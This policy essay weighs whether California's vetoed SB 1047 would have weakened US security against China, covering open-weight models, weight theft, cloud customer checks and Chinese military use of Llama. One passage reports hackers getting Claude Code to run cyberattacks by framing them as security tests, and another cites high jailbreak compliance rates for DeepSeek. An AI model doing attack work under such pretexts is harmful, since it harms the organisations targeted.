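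An earlier draft might have covered these efficient models. It applied to any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, even if the developer used less computing. Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* describes an amendment that replaced this test with a requirement that a model use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The change exempted efficient open models from any country, including the United States.

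Opponents had a stronger argument about the next generation of models. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that Llama 4 would probably need almost ten times as much computing as Llama 3. That would have been nearly four times the bill's threshold, so it was reasonable in August 2024 to expect the bill to cover Meta's next flagship. But by the estimate in the table, Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, reached only about half the threshold, and Meta did not release it with the others.

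Some newer open-weight models may have passed 10^26 operations, since training runs keep growing, but developers do not always publish the figures needed to estimate the total. The $100 million test would still have exempted some of these models. At $2 per chip-hour and Meta's 2024 efficiency, 10^26 operations cost about $160 million, so if computing prices had fallen by about 40%, a developer could have passed 10^26 without being covered.

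### Open-weight models since the veto

Chinese developers already had strong open-weight models before the legislature voted. In June 2024 *What policy makers need to know about AI* rated Qwen 2 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 as generally stronger than Meta's Llama 3 70B. DeepSeek released V3 in December and R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 20 January 2025. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had expected.

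Both sides in the wider argument over regulation used DeepSeek as evidence. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that DeepSeek showed the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing", and asked for federal relief from state AI laws. In January, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had instead called for tighter export controls. He wrote that DeepSeek's V3 model roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, and that its low cost fitted the normal fall in prices. Anthropic had told Newsom in August 2024 that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs.

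Chinese open models then spread quickly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers had about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in the year to August 2025, while American developers had just under 16%. California had no frontier AI law at the time, since Newsom did not sign SB 53 until September 2025.

Meta became less committed to open release. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He also told investors that publishing very large models might mainly help competitors. Neither reason depended on a state law. OpenAI, by contrast, released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. OpenAI reported that training the larger version took about 2.1 million chip-hours, far too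 few to reach either of SB 1047's thresholds.

The United States has kept its lead in the most capable models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found that DeepSeek's best model was behind American ones on almost every test, and that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked three closed American models highest: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

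Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reported that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, led open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December. Chinese companies also withhold the weights of some models. Alibaba did so when it launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*.

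China took the lead in open-weight models, as Stoica reportedly feared, even though SB 1047 was vetoed. The bill could still have made the American position worse if it had become law. Meta might have pulled back sooner if it had expected legal duties for its next large model, and OpenAI's lawyers might have been more nervous about gpt-oss even though the bill did not cover it. But the bill would have covered none of the models in the table. The American release it was most likely to stop was a very large open model, trained with several times the computing power used for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta was the company most likely to publish such a model, and it had its own reasons to hold back.

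## Whether the bill would have weakened or strengthened national security

A law that narrowed the American lead over China could still have made the United States safer if it reduced other dangers by more. Opponents of SB 1047 expected it to make the country less safe, for two reasons. They argued that a slower AI industry would leave the country weaker against China, and that dealing with weapons and espionage is the federal government's job. The second argument would hold even if the bill didn't slow the industry.

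### Khosla's ranking and the trade associations' warning

Before Wiener introduced the bill, Khosla had argued that China was a greater danger than sentient AI. In a November 2023 op-ed, excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of AI*, he ranked a technologically superior China at the top of the risks, alongside cyberwar and AI that manipulates voters. He put biological warfare by America's adversaries in the middle and sentient AI at the bottom. Fortune (2023) reported that at a conference the next month, he compared the risk of sentient AI killing humanity to that of an asteroid strike and called China a risk "orders of magnitude" higher.

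This fuller ranking weakens his case against the bill. SB 1047 dealt with biological weapons, which Khosla considered a medium risk, and large cyberattacks, which he considered a top risk. To show that the bill was bad for security, he needed to argue that it would increase the danger from China by more than it reduced those two risks, and he does not appear to have done so. After the veto, he called Wiener "clueless" about AI's national security dangers, according to Founders' Daily Briefing's *Khosla attacks AI Bill Author*.

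Khosla also wanted stricter limits on open models than the bill contained. He told Albergotti (2024), in *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI’s climate impact*, that the United States should not allow anyone to open-source state-of-the-art models, and he mentioned China as one reason. Yet in his op-ed a month earlier, he had cited the possible loss of American open-source leadership as an argument against SB 1047.

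The trade associations SIIA and CTA predicted instead that the bill would send users to "less safe foreign models". There is good evidence that some Chinese models are easier to misuse. In September 2025 the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. But the associations did not explain why users would switch, and users would have had a reason to do so only if the bill made American models scarcer or worse.

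They also said that the bill would restrict red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The final text mostly avoided this problem by exempting reasonable evaluation from the duties that applied before release.

### Whether weapons risks belonged to Washington

OpenAI argued in its letter that federal bodies such as the National Security Council, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were best placed to manage chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If states competed for the few people who understand these risks, it said, they would "dilute the already limited expertise". It thought states should work on problems such as deepfakes and biased hiring software instead.

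Federal agencies have classified intelligence and weapons knowledge that California lacks. The bill would also have created some competition for experts. It reserved one of the nine seats on the Board of Frontier Models for a weapons specialist and another for a specialist in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Attorney General would have needed expert help to bring a case, and private auditors would have hired from the same small pool.

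But the companies would have done most of the testing themselves, and the bill would have given federal bodies considerable influence over it. Developers would have had to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The bill's duties would not have applied where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract, and no part of the law would have applied where federal law preempted (overrode) it. Congress could therefore have replaced SB 1047 at any time by passing its own law.

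Much of the disagreement was about whether Congress would act, and Wiener expected it not to. In a letter to Lofgren, published by Safe Secure AI (2024), a website supporting the bill, he wrote that apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks to share data". Lofgren and Eshoo's letter to the Assembly's speaker, published by House Science Committee Democrats, described the federal work under way. This included fifteen hearings since 2019 in which AI risks were a major focus, though the hearings had placed no duties on developers.

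The federal work was also at risk. Industry groups wanted California to wait for standards that came from President Biden's executive order on AI. Lovely (2024) pointed out in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that Republicans had promised to reverse that order. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

Khosla's view of government was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. He told Albergotti that governments cannot hire people who can keep up with AI, because companies pay far more. If he was right, federal agencies would also struggle to hire them.

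Although Newsom vetoed the bill, he rejected the idea that security was the federal government's responsibility alone. He noted that state agencies were already analysing how AI might threaten California's critical infrastructure.

### The bill's protections against theft

Supporters thought the bill would make the country safer. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), a statement from Scott Wiener's office, argued that testing models for catastrophic risks "can only strengthen our national security" and cited endorsements from two former defence officials.

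Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the bill "thoughtfully navigates the serious risks" of AI to civil society and national security, according to The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation*. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological programs, warned that the theft of a powerful AI system by America's adversaries "would impose considerable risks on us all", and welcomed the bill's security requirements.

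If China stole a model's weights, it would get the finished model without paying for the research or the training run, so the United States could lose its lead faster through poor security than through the burden of compliance.

The bill would have required developers to have reasonable cybersecurity protections in place before training a covered model, including protections against "advanced persistent threats", its term for skilled and well-funded attackers who combine methods such as hacking, physical intrusion and deception. Foreign intelligence services are the obvious example. The rule would have covered the model and any copies the developer controlled, but it could not have protected weights that a company had already published.

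*A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, an essay posted while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, argued that no company can keep out a patient and determined attacker and that the bill would punish the victim. It added that an attacker might get in through a company's outside auditor, whose email attachments employees would trust. Commenters replied that the bill required appropriate protections and did not make companies liable for every successful attack.

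The commenters were right about the final text. It required only "reasonable" protections, and the version the essay quoted did not include that word. The concern about auditors was more serious because the bill would have given them access to unredacted safety documents.

The bill's security rule may have demanded too little. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, describes 38 ways to attack a developer and five levels of security, the highest designed to withstand the most capable states. It concludes that reaching that level would take much more investment. Because the bill let courts measure a developer against its rivals, a company whose rivals were equally vulnerable could have met the legal standard and still lost its model weights to a foreign intelligence service.

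### Reports of theft and checks on cloud customers

SB 1047 would have required companies to report stolen model weights to California's Attorney General within 72 hours. Early warning could have helped the authorities limit the damage and alerted other companies to the same attackers. But the duty would have applied only if the theft "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. A company could have argued that it did not need to report a theft by a foreign government because that government wanted the model for commercial or intelligence purposes. The report would also have gone to a state official, although the FBI investigates foreign espionage.

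The bill's whistleblower rules might have exposed weak security before a theft. They would have protected employees who told the Attorney General that a developer was breaking the law, including the bill's cybersecurity requirements. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, said he had warned its board about poor protection against foreign spies. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him for this warning.

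The bill would have required cloud providers to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and to assess whether they meant to train one. Providers would also have had to record how those customers paid, what they wanted the computing for and which internet addresses they used, keep the records for seven years, and show them to the Attorney General on request. The rules would have applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. At full theoretical speed, the smallest such cluster would take about 12 days to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

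These checks might have deterred customers from giving false names, but they would not have stopped a Chinese lab that gave its real name, because the provider had no duty to refuse anyone or to inform the federal government. A lab could also have stayed below the threshold, as DeepSeek did with V3. The fine for a provider's first violation was at most $50,000, which is trivial next to a $100 million computing contract.

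### Chinese military use of Llama

A month after the veto, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had built ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering military questions, by fine-tuning one of Meta's Llama models with 13 billion parameters. The six researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the army's Academy of Military Science. Meta said the use was unauthorised and violated its terms, but it could do little to enforce them once the weights were public.

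Other Chinese institutions were trying similar things. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, researchers at AVIC, a state-owned aerospace and defence company, used Llama 2 to plan radar jamming in a simulation and improved their scores by about 25–31%. Police in the city of Yueqing were studying how to use Llama to summarise incidents and classify reports.

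ChatBIT's military value is unclear. Its makers reported that it beat Vicuna-13B, another model based on Llama, on measures of text quality, but they did not report that the army had put it into service. They trained it on only 100,000 military dialogue records. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called that "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what new capabilities training on so little data could have produced.

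SB 1047 would not have prevented any of this. Meta had released the models before Wiener introduced the bill, and they were far too small for it to cover. Jamestown Foundation says the base model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on one trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, that training takes about 8 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the bill's threshold. Answering questions about weapons systems would not normally have counted as a critical harm either. And the bill's definition of a "person" left out governments, so the Chinese army would have had no duties under it.

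The case shows that open American models can help a rival's military as well as American companies, which complicates the argument that releasing more of them is good for security. But limiting their release would protect security less now that strong Chinese open models exist. In October 2025, Reuters reported on Chinese military tenders that mentioned DeepSeek.

### Copying, insider theft and state hacking

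Labs can also copy a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

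SB 1047 would have done little about distillation. Its cloud rules covered customers who rented computing power, not those who paid to ask a model questions. Its duty to report theft covered model weights, which distillation does not take. Developers had to protect a covered model from "unauthorized access" and "misuse", which might include the use of fraudulent accounts. But the protections had to match the model's risks, and a court could easily have read this to mean catastrophic risks, not commercial copying.

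Stopping distillation would not have stopped China's progress either. Toner (2026), a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, testified to the Senate that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies but that several other factors matter at least as much. She described Chinese AI scientists as "genuinely innovative". She also warned that American companies were vulnerable to hacking and to insiders. Those threats are closer than distillation to what the bill's security rules were meant to stop.

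The best-documented case of insider theft involved AI hardware and software rather than model weights. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files on Google's AI chips and data-centre software while secretly working with Chinese companies. The bill's security duty would have applied only to models, not to those files, though stricter controls on staff might have protected them incidentally.

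Chinese state hackers have also used American models directly. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that one group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The hackers got Claude to do most of the work by presenting the attacks as legitimate security tests.

If SB 1047 had covered the model, Anthropic would have had to test beforehand whether it could help with major attacks on infrastructure and take reasonable care to prevent them. Anthropic already ran tests of this kind. The bill might not have required the company to report the espionage campaign, since spying does not necessarily increase the risk of a critical harm.

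The bill would therefore have done most to prevent the theft of a frontier model's weights, the danger Weber described, and little about the ways China is known to have used American AI. Its security rules were modest but would have tended to strengthen national security, and opponents did not show that the bill would have done enough harm in other ways to outweigh that benefit.

### The China argument in federal politics

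After the veto, members of Congress used the argument about China against state AI laws in general. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China win the AI race. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

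President Trump then tried to achieve something similar without Congress through a December 2025 executive order, which presented state regulation as an obstacle in a race with foreign adversaries. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous, and asked officials to draft federal legislation. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stayed in force. Wiener said in February 2026 that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

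Preemption is common in American law, but usually there is a federal law to replace the state ones. The Verge Today noted that when OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws, there were effectively no federal ones. Congress had also failed to pass a bill giving the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. OpenAI had endorsed such a bill and cited it as an example of federal progress in its letter against SB 1047.

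An executive order created a federal system for reviewing frontier models in June 2026. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that the order made the National Security Agency responsible for evaluating the risks. OpenAI wanted CAISI, a civilian body, to do it. The order gives federal experts the central role that OpenAI had asked for in 2024, but companies can decline to take part, whereas SB 1047 would have made testing compulsory.

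The administration has also responded to particular models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In August 2026, five Democratic senators called those responses unpredictable and opaque (Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In their letter, they asked what standards the administration used to decide that a model was too dangerous to release, and what legal authority it had to restrict one (U.S. Senate, 2026).

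Federal policy restricts access to computing power more than SB 1047 would have. The chip rule of November 2026 requires licences, whereas the bill would only have made providers keep records of their customers. But Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to test frontier models for catastrophic risks, protect their weights or report thefts. The compulsory safety rules for frontier developers come from state laws in California, New York and Illinois.
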